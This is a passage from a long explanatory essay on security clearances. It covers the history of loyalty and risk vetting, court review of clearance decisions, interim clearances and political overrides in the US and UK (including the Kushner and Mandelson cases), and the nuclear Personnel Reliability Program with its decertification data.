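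Military Times' *Mental health doesn't cost troops security clearances, data shows* (2023) reported an earlier, lower count of 68 denials and revocations on purely psychological grounds, out of nearly 5.4 million decisions since 2012. Such cases are extremely rare by either count. The figures cannot include people who avoided treatment for fear of losing a clearance, which DCSA acknowledges many service members do.

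### From disloyalty to risk

The first peacetime program to screen the whole federal civil service judged loyalty directly. President Truman's Executive Order 9835 of 1947 required an investigation of every employee, and agencies were to dismiss anyone they had reasonable grounds to believe was disloyal. Evidence could include membership in an organization that the attorney general had listed as subversive, or "sympathetic association" with one. In 1951 Truman lowered the threshold for dismissal to reasonable doubt about an employee's loyalty.

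President Eisenhower replaced the program in 1953 with Executive Order 10450. *The Origins of SEAD 4*, a history by the law firm Tully Rinckey, explains that the order required a person's employment to be "clearly consistent" with national security. An agency could now dismiss employees it did not believe were disloyal if their habits or associations made them a risk. The order's list of such habits included drunkenness, drug addiction and "sexual perversion".

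Officials used that last phrase to force thousands of gay men and lesbians out of government. They argued that a foreign agent could blackmail anyone with a secret. A Senate subcommittee had made the same argument in 1950, and its main example was Alfred Redl, an Austro-Hungarian intelligence officer who had spied for Russia before the First World War. The policy itself created much of the danger, because employees who would lose their careers if exposed had far more to fear from a blackmailer. In 1995 Executive Order 12968 forbade officials to draw an inference solely from a person's sexual orientation, and SEAD 4 contains the same rule.

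The change from judging loyalty to judging risk is clearest in the case of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Many of his friends and relatives had been Communists, and in 1943 he gave security officers a false account of an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear program, knew this when it cleared him in 1947. By 1953 he had made enemies by opposing a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and that December the commission suspended his clearance.

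A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in the spring of 1954. It concluded that he was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because his attitude to the hydrogen bomb had disturbed the majority. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the result by four votes to one, but its majority relied on "fundamental defects" in his character and on his Communist associations, not on his attitude to the hydrogen bomb. His lawyers could not see some of the evidence, and the FBI had tapped his phone calls, including conversations with them. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department inherited the commission's work, vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules in reaching it.

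Procedures improved after the case of William Greene, an aeronautical engineer and general manager at a Navy contractor who lost his clearance and then his job over alleged links to Communists. The evidence included statements from informants whose names he never learned and whom he could not question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the President had authorized a program that took away a person's livelihood in this way, but it did not decide whether the Constitution would allow one. President Eisenhower responded with Executive Order 10865, the origin of the hearings that DOHA now holds.

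### What courts will review

*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) settled who can review the substance of a clearance decision. Thomas Egan, a laborer at a Trident submarine facility, had convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, had not disclosed earlier convictions, and had a history of drinking. The Navy refused him a clearance and then dismissed him, because every job at the facility required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal.

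The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board could not examine whether the Navy had rightly refused the clearance. The board could check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had refused one, whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, and whether it could have moved him to other work. The Court reasoned that outsiders lack the expertise to predict who will leak secrets or to decide how much risk is acceptable. It added that clearance decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials", and that nobody has a right to a clearance.

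*Egan* concerned an administrative board and left room for Congress to provide otherwise, but lower courts have generally also declined to review the merits of clearance decisions. Courts can still hear some claims. In *Webster v. Doe*, decided later in 1988, the Supreme Court let a CIA employee dismissed after disclosing that he was gay pursue constitutional claims against the agency. That case concerned a dismissal, however, and a person who simply thinks an adjudicator weighed the file badly cannot challenge the decision in court.

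### Misfortune, dissent and pressure

Critics can point to guidelines that penalize people for things they did not choose, such as debt caused by illness or parents who live under a hostile government. Defenders reply that a clearance decision doesn't assign blame. They argue that how a person became vulnerable shouldn't matter to the government because it doesn't matter to a foreign agent looking for someone to recruit or threaten.

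The government can defend its guidelines on foreign ties as measures of an applicant's vulnerability to pressure. Adjudicators look at the country, the closeness of the relationship and the applicant's ties to the United States, all of which affect whether pressure would succeed. This defense is weaker for the guidelines on debt, which treat unpaid hospital bills more leniently than gambling losses, even though both can leave someone equally in need of money. The guidelines judge character as well as vulnerability, which makes them fairer to unlucky applicants but also means that the government can't defend them purely as measures of risk.

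Luck still matters because both sympathetic conditions require the applicant to have done something about the debts, which is easier with savings or a steady income. An applicant who is refused clearance can also lose the salary that would have paid the creditors.

The exclusion of gay employees is a reason to be careful with any argument that people are security risks because they are vulnerable to coercion. Punishing people for a secret gives them a reason to keep it and gives a blackmailer something to use. Mental health poses a milder version of the same problem. Few people lose a clearance over a mental health condition, but those who think it is common may hide a condition or leave it untreated, which makes them less reliable.

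The written rules protect political dissent better than they did in 1947. Under Guideline A, disagreeing with government policy isn't a concern unless it involves violence or illegal means, although "sympathy" with people who use them is a loose test. Guideline L is broader, since even volunteering for an organization that publishes on defense or foreign affairs may raise a concern if it conflicts with a person's security duties. Allegiance doesn't appear in the 2017 count, which suggests that adjudicators rarely refuse people openly for their views.

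Officials can still refuse people a clearance for their views by citing other grounds. In Oppenheimer's case, the hydrogen bomb dispute helped to start the proceedings and influenced the board, but it was no longer among the grounds when the commission ruled. Almost anyone's file contains something that would support a refusal under Guideline E (personal conduct) or Guideline F (financial considerations). Since *Egan*, courts have seldom been willing to examine whether an official used such a detail as a pretext.

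## Interim clearances and political decisions that override vetting

An adjudicator normally decides whether to grant access after an investigation, but some people receive or lose access without that decision. Security officials can grant temporary eligibility after a few quick checks, expecting the full investigation to confirm the results. In an override, someone with more authority, often a politician, replaces the adjudicators' judgment or bypasses them.

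### Temporary eligibility

Security Executive Agent Directive 8, ODNI's *Temporary Eligibility* (2020), governs these early decisions. It applies to people waiting for a first clearance, people who briefly need a higher level than they hold, and people filling sensitive positions. Officials must determine that the arrangement is in the interest of national security. The term "temporary" has replaced "interim" in the rules for contractors, according to *Interim Security Clearance*, a guide on ClearedJobs.Net.

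Interim clearance checks depend heavily on what applicants write about themselves. Before giving a contractor's employee an interim clearance, DCSA requires a questionnaire that raises no concerns, a clean FBI fingerprint check, proof of citizenship and, where they exist, clean local records. Interim access to Top Secret or SCI has traditionally required more checks. Under the 1997 standards that Directive 8 replaced, reproduced in CustomsMobile's copy of the federal regulations, officials also had to review FBI investigative records and two government indexes of past investigations, and immediately request an expedited full investigation.

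Officials can issue an interim clearance 5 to 10 days after they receive a properly completed form, according to ClearanceJobs' *What is an interim security clearance?*. A full investigation takes two or three months on average. An applicant who doesn't get an interim clearance waits with a status of "Eligibility Pending". Defense Department records used to show "declined" instead.

An interim clearance gives less access than a final one at the same level. A contractor's employee with an interim Secret clearance can see ordinary Secret documents but not Restricted Data, NATO information or material on secure communications. An interim Top Secret clearance gives access to those three categories only up to the Secret level. Executive Order 12968 also limits temporary eligibility to the particular kinds of information the job requires. Under the older standards in CustomsMobile's *Additional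 requirements by agencies*, temporary eligibility was valid only at the agency that granted it and at others that had expressly agreed to accept it.

Most interim clearances end when an adjudicator grants final eligibility. If the adjudicator refuses, access ends at once. Officials can also withdraw an interim clearance as soon as the investigation turns up a problem. A contractor's employee can't appeal a withdrawal, because it doesn't count as a denial.

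Agencies also make preliminary determinations, which are separate from interim clearances and let new employees start work while their vetting continues. The estimate that about 80 percent of vetted workers start before a final decision refers to preliminary determinations, so the share who see classified material that early is probably much smaller.

The government publishes little about how often people lose an interim clearance. The best available figure is that 486 contractors were refused a clearance in 2017, all of whom had earlier received an interim decision. Calculating a rate would also require the number of interim clearances issued that year. The rate is probably low, since the Defense Department refuses less than 1 percent of its whole caseload. But Daniel Payne, who ran the agency then responsible for contractors' clearances, said in August 2017 that he was withdrawing interim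 clearances every week, and that murderers and rapists had held them. Most of the 486 refusals involved money, and interim decisions rest largely on a questionnaire from which applicants can omit debts.

Temporary eligibility can also last for many months. Rob Porter worked as White House staff secretary for about a year on an interim clearance. In that job he controlled the flow of papers to President Trump. During that time the FBI told the White House that two of his former wives had accused him of abuse. Porter denied the accusations and resigned in February 2018, after newspapers published them. John Kelly, the chief of staff, then ended interim Top Secret access for staff whose investigations had been pending since before June 2017. Jared Kushner, the President's son-in-law and adviser, was among those who lost access.

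### Overrides that grant access

Kushner received a final clearance that May. NBC News reported in January 2019 that two career security specialists had recommended against it, partly because of concerns about foreign influence, and that their supervisor, Carl Kline, had overruled them. The New York Times reported a month later that Trump, who had earlier denied any role, had ordered Kelly to grant the clearance.

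Tricia Newbold, who managed adjudications in the same White House office, told House Oversight Committee staff in March 2019 that this was part of a pattern. She had kept a list of 25 people whose denials more senior officials had overturned since 2018, according to a memorandum that the committee's Democratic chairman, Elijah Cummings, released on April 1. The reasons for the denials included foreign influence, conflicts of interest, financial problems, drug use and criminal conduct. She said that in one senior official's case, Kline had noted only that the activities in question came before government service, without addressing the concerns in the file. Republicans on the committee replied that she had described only a handful of the 25 cases as very serious.

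Newbold was one witness, and she had a grievance because the office had suspended her without pay that January, but her job gave her direct knowledge of the files. Superiors may overrule an adjudicator, and SEAD 4 provides for waivers, which record the unresolved problem. Her central complaint was that the approvals she described did not record such problems, and that complaint does not depend on whether each of the 25 deserved a denial.

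On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump bypassed the adjudicators who vet White House staff. The White House's *Memorandum To Resolve the Backlog of Security Clearances* (2025) blamed the Biden administration for a backlog that kept new staff from entering the building or using its computers. It immediately granted interim Top Secret clearances, with access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), to everyone on a list drawn up by the White House Counsel, the President's chief lawyer.

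| | Ordinary temporary eligibility | The 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Security officials authorized by the agency head | The President, for people the White House Counsel lists |
| Checks required first | Review of the questionnaire and certain records | None mentioned |
| Access | Particular kinds of information needed for the job | Top Secret and SCI |
| How it ends | A final decision or an earlier withdrawal | After six months at most, or when the Counsel revokes it |

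The Counsel could add names later. Slow vetting is a problem for a new administration, which has to fill hundreds of posts at once. The complaint in the memorandum was about entry to buildings and use of computers, for which the government has a separate, lighter procedure. The remedy, however, gave listed staff access to some of the most sensitive intelligence the government holds. Granting SCI access directly also removed the CIA's second review. According to NBC, after Kline approved Kushner for Top Secret, the CIA reviewed the file and did not grant him SCI access.

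An agency head can also waive a single check. ProPublica reported in late 2025 that FBI Director Kash Patel had waived the polygraph test for Dan Bongino, then the deputy director, and two other senior staff. The FBI denied that any of them had failed a polygraph. Scientists dispute the accuracy of polygraphs, so nobody can say how much the waivers weakened security. The bureau requires ordinary recruits to take the test and rejects those who fail.

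### The vetting of Peter Mandelson

The British government faced a similar dispute over Peter Mandelson, a former cabinet minister whom then Prime Minister Keir Starmer chose as ambassador to the United States in December 2024. Parliament has since made officials explain publicly, in unusual detail, how they reached their decision.

Simon Case, the cabinet secretary and most senior civil servant, advised in November 2024 that Mandelson should get security clearance before any announcement. Starmer's office announced the appointment before he had it. Officials then debated whether Mandelson needed Developed Vetting, the most thorough level, because by convention members of the House of Lords did not. On December 23 they decided that he did, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Interim Permanent Under-Secretary at the FCDO* (2026), a summary of the Foreign Office's answers to Parliament.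 In the meantime the Foreign Office had given him an exemption that let him walk around its main building unaccompanied and use information classified up to Secret.

United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), the central vetting service, interviewed Mandelson twice. On January 28, 2025, it recommended that the Foreign Office deny him clearance, as Starmer later told the House of Commons in a statement carried by Westminster Brief. The vetters' summary rated the case a "high concern", but they also called it "very borderline" and recommended managing the risk robustly if he was cleared.

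The Foreign Office made the decision and did not have to follow UKSV's recommendation. Catherine Little, the top official at the Cabinet Office, said in evidence published in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Work of the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026) that the government let the department keep the final say when it centralized vetting because almost everyone there needs Developed Vetting. The Foreign Office told Parliament that it went against UKSV's recommendations more than once a month, which it called unusual but not exceptional.

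On January 29 Ian Collard, the Foreign Office's director of security, briefed Olly Robbins, the department's top official, who approved the clearance subject to measures to reduce the risk. Neither had read the vetters' summary of about ten pages, and Collard's team had briefed him orally. Nobody took a formal note of the meeting. Collard recorded the decision and the measures in an email, but Little testified that the email did not set out the risks.

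Those involved disagree about whether this was an override. According to The Irish Times' *Senior official says Downing St put pressure on him* (2026), Robbins told MPs that the vetters had considered Mandelson a borderline case and leaned towards denial. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Sir Oliver Robbins KCMG CB* (2026) summarises his written account, in which he denied that UKSV had failed Mandelson or that the Foreign Office had overruled it. Little also thought that officials had followed due process. Starmer disagreed with them about what officials should have told ministers. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), he said officials could have told him about the recommendation without revealing the confidential details behind it, and that he would not have gone ahead with the appointment if he had known.

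The prime minister's office put pressure on the officials. In the transcript published by UK Parliament, Robbins described a "generally dismissive attitude" to the vetting, though he insisted that the vetting itself met the normal standard. Collard said he had felt pressure to deliver a quick result but did not think it had affected his judgment. The Foreign Affairs Committee found in its July 2026 report, *The appointment of Peter Mandelson as British Ambassador to the United States*, that Starmer's office had "essentially forced" the choice on the Foreign Office, according to The Standard's *Mandelson appointment as US envoy disastrous for UK committee*. None of the officials described a minister ordering them to disregard the vetters. Such an order was hardly necessary, because after the announcement a refusal would embarrass the government and, Robbins feared, damage relations with the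 Trump administration.

Starmer dismissed Mandelson in September 2025 after newly released emails showed how close Mandelson had been to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He also changed the rules so that ministers cannot announce such an appointment until the candidate has passed vetting. In April 2026, after learning about the recommendation, he dismissed Robbins too. Robbins began a legal challenge in July, according to Civil Service World's *Olly Robbins launches legal challenge over Mandelson vetting sacking* (2026). A former judge, Adrian Fulford, is reviewing the vetting system. The government had not published his findings by mid-October, when UK Parliament's *Mandelson report* (2026) reported that ministers were waiting for them before responding to the committee's recommendations on vetting.

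It is also unclear how far the Foreign Office enforced its measures to reduce the risk. In UK Parliament's *Dame Emily Thornberry comments on Mandelson papers* (November 26, 2026), the committee's chair asked which meetings Mandelson had been barred from and what information officials had withheld from him. She said he had kept a stake in his consultancy, Global Counsel, and held unrecorded meetings with one of its clients, the software company Palantir. An official who clears a borderline candidate on conditions relies on colleagues to enforce the conditions, which is hard when the candidate is the most senior person in the embassy.

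### Overrides that remove access

Former senior officials often keep their eligibility so that their successors can consult them. On the same day as the memorandum on White House staff, Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearances still held by former intelligence officials who had signed a letter in October 2020. The letter had said that the release of emails attributed to Joe Biden's son Hunter looked like a Russian operation. The order also covered John Bolton, a former national security adviser who had become a critic of Trump. In March 2025 a second memorandum withdrew access from more than a dozen named people, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton, on the ground that their access was no longer in the national interest. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 more current and former officials.

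The March memorandum also named Mark Zaid, a lawyer who has spent three decades representing government employees, many of them whistleblowers. One client was the intelligence official whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. Losing a clearance has little effect on a former president, but Zaid needs one to represent clients whose cases involve classified information. He sued in May 2025.

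That spring Trump also issued executive orders against several law firms that had represented his opponents or employed lawyers who had investigated him. The orders told agencies to suspend the clearances of everyone at each firm while they reviewed whether access was in the national interest. They also told agencies to limit the access of the firms' lawyers to federal buildings and to look for ways to end contracts with the firms' clients. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued. In May and June 2025 four district judges in Washington ruled for them, finding that the orders punished the firms for the clients and causes they had taken on. The government appealed.

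Zaid won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a plaintiff while the case continues, on December 23, 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, district judge Amir Ali found that Zaid was likely to succeed on several claims and barred the government from enforcing the memorandum against him. Agencies can still revoke his clearance for other reasons through their ordinary procedures, and the injunction does not protect anyone else on the list.

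The government appealed on January 6, 2026, and the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit granted its request for a faster schedule. The court heard argument on May 14 but had not ruled by late June, according to the Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). The institute had joined the American Civil Liberties Union and others in a brief supporting Zaid.

### Whether courts can review a president's revocation

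The government argues that courts cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance or issue an injunction against the President. It first cites *Egan*, in which the Supreme Court refused to let an administrative board second-guess the Navy's judgment on a clearance. The government reasons that if outsiders can't second-guess a Navy security officer, they have even less right to second-guess the President, from whom the officer's authority comes. Presidents also issued the executive orders that promise applicants a statement of reasons and an appeal, and a president can depart from them.

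There is also a practical argument against letting courts review the motive for revoking a clearance. Almost anyone who loses one can allege that the official had a bad motive. If that allegation were enough to get into court, judges would have to examine classified files to decide whether the stated reason was the real one, which is close to deciding whether the person was a risk. A government worried about such lawsuits might let people it had good reason to distrust keep their clearances.

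Zaid's side accepts that judges may not predict who will leak secrets, but argues that his case doesn't require them to, because no official made such a prediction about him. Ali agreed. He held that courts can't review the merits of a national security judgment but can review how the government took a clearance away, and that Zaid had received no individual assessment. The D.C. Circuit made a similar distinction in 1993 in *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg*, holding that *Egan* did not stop employees from challenging the constitutionality of questions on a clearance form.

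Ali found three likely violations of the Constitution:

- **Free speech.** The revocation appeared to be retaliation for representing whistleblowers and others whose interests were opposed to the government's.
- **Due process.** The government had shut Zaid out of his chosen profession and publicly accused him of disloyalty without giving him any chance to respond.
- **Right to counsel.** The revocation interfered with his clients' right to choose their lawyer.

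The Knight Institute and the other groups add that if the government retaliates against one lawyer, others who need clearances will avoid clients it dislikes. Someone who is accused of leaking, or who reports misconduct at an intelligence agency, could then struggle to find a lawyer cleared to read the evidence.

The disagreement is over whether a judge can examine the reason for a revocation without also judging the risk. In Zaid's case that looks possible, since the President put him on a list with political opponents and the government pointed to no investigation of his conduct. It would be much harder if an agency had spent a month reviewing his file and found a lapse under Guideline K, which covers the handling of protected information. If Zaid wins only the right to an individual assessment, an agency that wants to punish him could still conduct one and find a pretext in his file, and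 a court would probably not examine that pretext.

A more serious weakness in the government's position is that if no court can ask why a president revoked a clearance, a president could openly revoke the clearances of every Catholic or every registered Democrat. In *Webster v. Doe* the Supreme Court was reluctant to assume that Congress had left constitutional claims with no court to hear them, but the Court was interpreting a statute, so the case doesn't settle whether courts can review a president's own decision.

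### What an override does to a clearance

One view is that an adverse vetting recommendation has no effect if the President overrides it. If all authority over classified information comes from the President, adjudicators only give advice, which the President can ignore, and a person the President clears is as fully cleared as anyone else. This is probably legally correct for the executive branch. In Britain, the Foreign Office has a similar power to depart from the vetters' recommendation.

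But people who handle secrets use clearances as evidence. An officer who is asked for a report can't investigate the colleague requesting it, so the officer relies on the colleague's clearance. It normally means that someone has checked the colleague's background and found no serious unresolved concern. After an override, the clearance is the same, but the evidence behind it is missing or unfavorable. The colleague may still be trustworthy, since vetting often raises concerns about people who would never leak anything, but the officer can no longer tell from the clearance.

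The damage from an override depends on whether officials record it. Agencies don't have to accept one another's interim clearances, or eligibility that carries a recorded exception such as a waiver. Another agency that sees the exception can review the problem and decide for itself. If a superior changes a denial to an approval without explanation, as Newbold alleged, the next agency sees an ordinary clearance and will normally accept it.

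Political revocations make the loss of a clearance less informative. Losing one used to suggest that an investigator had found something, which is why it can end a career, but an employer who learns that an applicant lost a clearance in 2025 can't assume that. People with clearances also have a reason to wonder whether they could lose them for reporting misconduct or for representing someone who has reported it. The system depends on their willingness to report problems, including their own, to the officials who decide whether they keep their access.

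## How the nuclear Personnel Reliability Program certifies and removes people

The Defense Department requires people in nuclear jobs to hold a clearance and also to pass the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), in which a commander decides whether they are fit for the duty and keeps checking for as long as they do it. A person with a valid Top Secret clearance can still be temporarily unfit to handle a nuclear weapon. For example, a warhead technician who is taking a strong painkiller, or whose child died last week, is no more likely than before to sell secrets, so no adjudicator would reopen the file, but the technician could make a serious mistake.

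The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016), an instruction to the armed services, defines reliability to include honesty, emotional stability and skill at the job as well as "unquestioned loyalty" to the country. In practice, commanders leave loyalty mostly to the clearance process. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) compares the PRP's suitability factors with the thirteen clearance guidelines and finds no PRP factor for allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior or outside activities. The PRP has one factor that the clearance guidelines lack, which covers sexual harassment and assault. Anyone who loses a clearance also loses PRP certification, but a person can lose certification and keep the clearance.

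### Critical and controlled positions

Every PRP position is either critical or controlled. People in critical positions have access to a weapon, or to the codes that control it, and enough technical knowledge to damage it or use it without authority. People in controlled positions have access without that knowledge, or they guard the weapons. Access here means the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, a critical component or the codes, not permission to see information. A visitor watched by certified people who could recognize a wrong act does not have access.

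| | Critical | Controlled | Outside the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Top Secret | Secret | None required by the PRP |
| Examples | Missile and bomber crews, submarine commanders, technicians who modify warheads, people who handle launch codes | Crews of transport planes carrying warheads, crane operators, guards who control entry | Clerks and cooks in nuclear units, some backup guard forces |

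These examples come from the Department of the Air Force's manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), which reprints the Defense Department's rules and adds the Air Force's own. The Air Force's security forces come under a parallel program, Arming and Use of Force, which has the same essential elements but different paperwork. Commanders must keep PRP positions to the minimum the mission needs and review the list every year.

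### How a commander certifies someone

A certifying official, usually the unit's commander, makes the decision. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), the manual for all the services, makes the commander "exclusively accountable" for judging who is fit. A reviewing official one level higher screens the certifying official first. Someone new to nuclear work then goes through these steps:

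1. The certifying official confirms that the person has the right clearance and that the investigation behind it is recent enough, normally within five years. The official then reads the personnel file, other official records and anything the unit knows locally about the person's conduct.
2. A competent medical authority, a clinician with special training for the program, or staff trained for the task, screen the person's health records. The clinician decides which medical facts bear on nuclear duty and passes those to the certifying official.
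3. The certifying official interviews the person alone and not as part of a routine welcome briefing. The interview covers the standards, the duty to report one's own problems and the duty to report other people's.
4. The person takes a drug test. In the Air Force it must fall within 30 duty days before or after certification.
5. The person shows the potential to do the technical work.
6. The certifying official weighs all of this and certifies the person in writing, or refuses.

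Everyone must also complete program training before starting nuclear duty, and the Air Force requires its personnel to repeat it at least every 15 months. People who control launch codes and similar material can face random polygraph tests that cover only espionage and related matters.

The Air Force does most of this screening before an airman travels to a nuclear base. A central office reviews the records within 60 days of the assignment notice and can turn down anyone up to the rank of technical sergeant or captain without asking the commander who would receive them. The airman's old base then has to monitor them until the new base takes over.

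A commander who needs someone in a critical position before the Top Secret investigation ends can grant an interim certification. Entry lists and badges must show the interim status, and two people with interim certification may not form a two-person team. The Air Force has stopped granting interim certification for controlled positions.

The medical step relies heavily on written records. Abrams, a physician at Stanford University, objected in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1986) that a candidate could pass it without meeting a doctor. He noted that mental health clinics kept their files separately, so the main record might not show that a person had needed psychiatric treatment. He proposed an examination of every candidate, an interview designed to assess emotional stability, and standardized psychological tests. The current manual still requires the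 clinician to evaluate a candidate only if the available records are inadequate.

### Watching people after certification

Certifying officials must observe their people "on a frequent and consistent basis" and have enough personal contact with them to do so. Certified people must also report anything about themselves that could affect their reliability, including treatment by a civilian doctor or over a video call. They must tell medical staff about their nuclear status before treatment, and they agree to let officials see their medical, police, employment and credit records.

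Certified people must also report concerns about each other. An airman who keeps quiet about a colleague's drinking may cast doubt on their own reliability. This rule gives the program its best chance of catching a problem early, because roommates and crewmates see things that databases don't record, but following it can put a friend's job at risk.

*Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) describes several deaths in 1989 and 1990 involving certified people at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State. Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, shot himself while on guard in a tower at the weapons facility. In the weeks before, he had talked about suicide, pushed a needle and thread through his skin, and told people that he had died fighting in Vietnam in an earlier life. Nobody had reported it. A year later Shyam Drizpaul, a missile technician on the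 submarine Michigan, killed two crewmates, a pawnshop clerk and himself. The Navy found that people had known about his heavy drinking, his unregistered handgun and his claim to be a trained assassin, but had not told his superiors. Recent reviews of the certified people involved had found nothing that might have led to their decertification.

By 1992 the Defense Department was revising the program, and its draft directive put more emphasis on peer reporting. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) also covers more specific screening criteria and periodic reinvestigations. A 1989 study found that the people who ran the program day to day had little formal training and mostly learned on the job.

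Commanders decide whether to remove people but must also fill shifts, which gives them a reason to overlook problems. In 1969 an Air Force major testified that he had kept three men guarding nuclear weapons after learning that they had dangerous psychiatric problems, because he was short of staff. Abrams also cites an Army company commander at a nuclear missile site who ignored a subordinate's request for drug detection for three months, knowing that he was unlikely to get replacements for certified soldiers.

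### Suspension, decertification and return

A certifying official who learns of a problem can suspend the person from nuclear duty without starting to remove them permanently. The official must suspend anyone suspected of suicidal behavior until they have a mental health assessment, and must at least suspend anyone diagnosed with alcohol use disorder. A suspension lasts up to three months, and the official can extend it in three-month steps to a total of one year. In the Air Force, if the problem remains, the official must finish decertifying the person by the end of that year.

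The certifying official must give written reasons for decertifying someone within 15 working days of the decision. The reviewing official then has 15 working days to announce a conclusion, and may first question the doctor, the personnel office and the person concerned. If the reviewing official agrees, the decertification goes on the person's permanent record; otherwise, the Air Force destroys the file.

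The ways a person can contest removal depend on the service. According to ClearanceJobs, the Army and Navy allow a written rebuttal, and the Navy also allows an appeal of the reviewing official's decision. Air Force personnel can only ask a higher authority to reconsider. Nobody in the program gets a hearing before an administrative judge, which is available to contractors' employees who lose a clearance.

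A decertified person can return if the reason for removal no longer exists and the head of the service, or an official acting for the head, approves. Returning after removal for alcohol use disorder requires intensive treatment, a year of strict compliance with aftercare and a favorable psychological evaluation.

### What disqualifies, and what commanders judge

The Department of Defense instruction lists six conditions that always end eligibility:

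- failing or refusing treatment after a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder
- trafficking, growing, making or selling illegal drugs, including cannabis
- ever having used a drug that could cause flashbacks, such as LSD
- a diagnosis of severe substance use disorder
- revocation of the person's security clearance
- the certifying official's loss of confidence in the person's reliability

The Air Force adds a positive drug test that an investigation confirms. Most of these conditions are matters of fact on which two officials would usually agree. The last, loss of confidence, lets a commander remove someone on a judgment about anything, so commanders have wide discretion even though the list is mandatory in form.

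Commanders judge everything else case by case, using nine suitability factors that include debt, crime, mental disorders and misuse of computers. For each factor, some circumstances count in the person's favor, much as in the clearance guidelines. Marijuana use before joining the service does not necessarily exclude someone, though a single use of LSD does, even at 17. A past mental disorder, including serious depression, may not exclude someone either, especially if a professional considers it cured or under control and unlikely to return.

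Certified people must have "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty", and the Air Force's computer codes for recording why someone was removed include "Attitude or Lack of Motivation" and "Mood and Feeling".

### What the decertification figures show

Abrams obtained the Defense Department's annual reports on the program. They show that decertification was common.

| Year | People in the program | Decertified | Rate |
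|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

These are annual rates, so the chance of removal during a whole tour was higher. Abrams estimated it at about 18 percent for someone who served four years in the program between 1975 and 1984.

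Over the 16 years to 1990 commanders decertified 66,133 people, for these reasons:

| Reason | Decertifications |
|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 |
| Courts-martial, convictions or contempt for authority | 10,660 |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation | 10,132 |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 |
| Negligence | 5,146 |

Attitude accounted for about a fifth of all removals from 1978 to 1989, the only years its figure covers. Drug abuse was the largest cause overall, but its share fell after the military adopted widespread urine tests and a zero-tolerance policy in 1981. Abrams considered these measures the main reason for the falling removal rate and found no evidence that commanders had become laxer. The program also shrank, as the military cut the number of weapons and storage sites and replaced some guards with automated surveillance.

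A decertification rate depends on both how many people become unreliable and how many of them the program catches. A rate of 3 percent could mean that 3 percent of people became unreliable and commanders found them all, or that 15 percent did and commanders found one in five. The rate alone doesn't show which is true, though the two situations call for opposite responses. A rising rate can be a good sign if people have begun to report more, and a falling one can result from better recruits, tougher drug tests or people not reporting problems. A single decision by senior leaders can also change the rate, as when the Air Force decertified dozens of people after a crew unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from Minot in 2007.

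The 1990 figure doesn't support Abrams's further conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. The number present at once equals the number removed each year multiplied by the average time, in years, between the start of a problem and the removal. If that delay averaged a year, 1,900 would be right, but if it averaged a month, about 160 people would have been present. Many of the 1,900 also had convictions or poor attitudes and weren't necessarily unstable. Because the figure includes these people but leaves out everyone commanders never caught, it is neither a minimum nor a maximum.

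When several reasons for removal apply to one person, the Air Force's current rules tell officials which to record, with drugs first, then alcohol, then medical and mental conditions. Someone with depression, debts and a positive drug test is therefore recorded as a drug case.

The program is now much smaller. In the mid-1980s it included 53,255 Air Force military and civilian personnel. An internal Air Force assessment counted 12,000 airmen in it in 2012, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked*. The services must still report the number of decertifications and the reasons for them to the Defense Department each February.

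### The Energy Department's program

The Energy Department, whose laboratories and plants design, build and dismantle the weapons, has its own version, the Human Reliability Program. The department's *Human Reliability Program*, the rule that created it, merged two earlier programs, the Personnel Security Assurance Program and the Personnel Assurance Program. The combined program covers people with unescorted access to certain nuclear materials, facilities and programs. Under 10 CFR 712, it is both a security and a safety program. It aims to identify people whose judgment may be impaired by illness, alcohol, drugs or any other condition of concern (Department of Energy, 2018).

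The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program uses several of the safeguards that Abrams wanted for the military. A physician examines each person and a psychologist interviews them, at the start and then every year. Candidates also take a written psychological test at the start and every third year after that. Officials must renew each certification every 12 months, whereas a PRP certification continues until the person leaves the position or loses it. Even the fast route to interim access includes a drug test and a psychological assessment, according to the department's *10 C.F.R. Part 712*.

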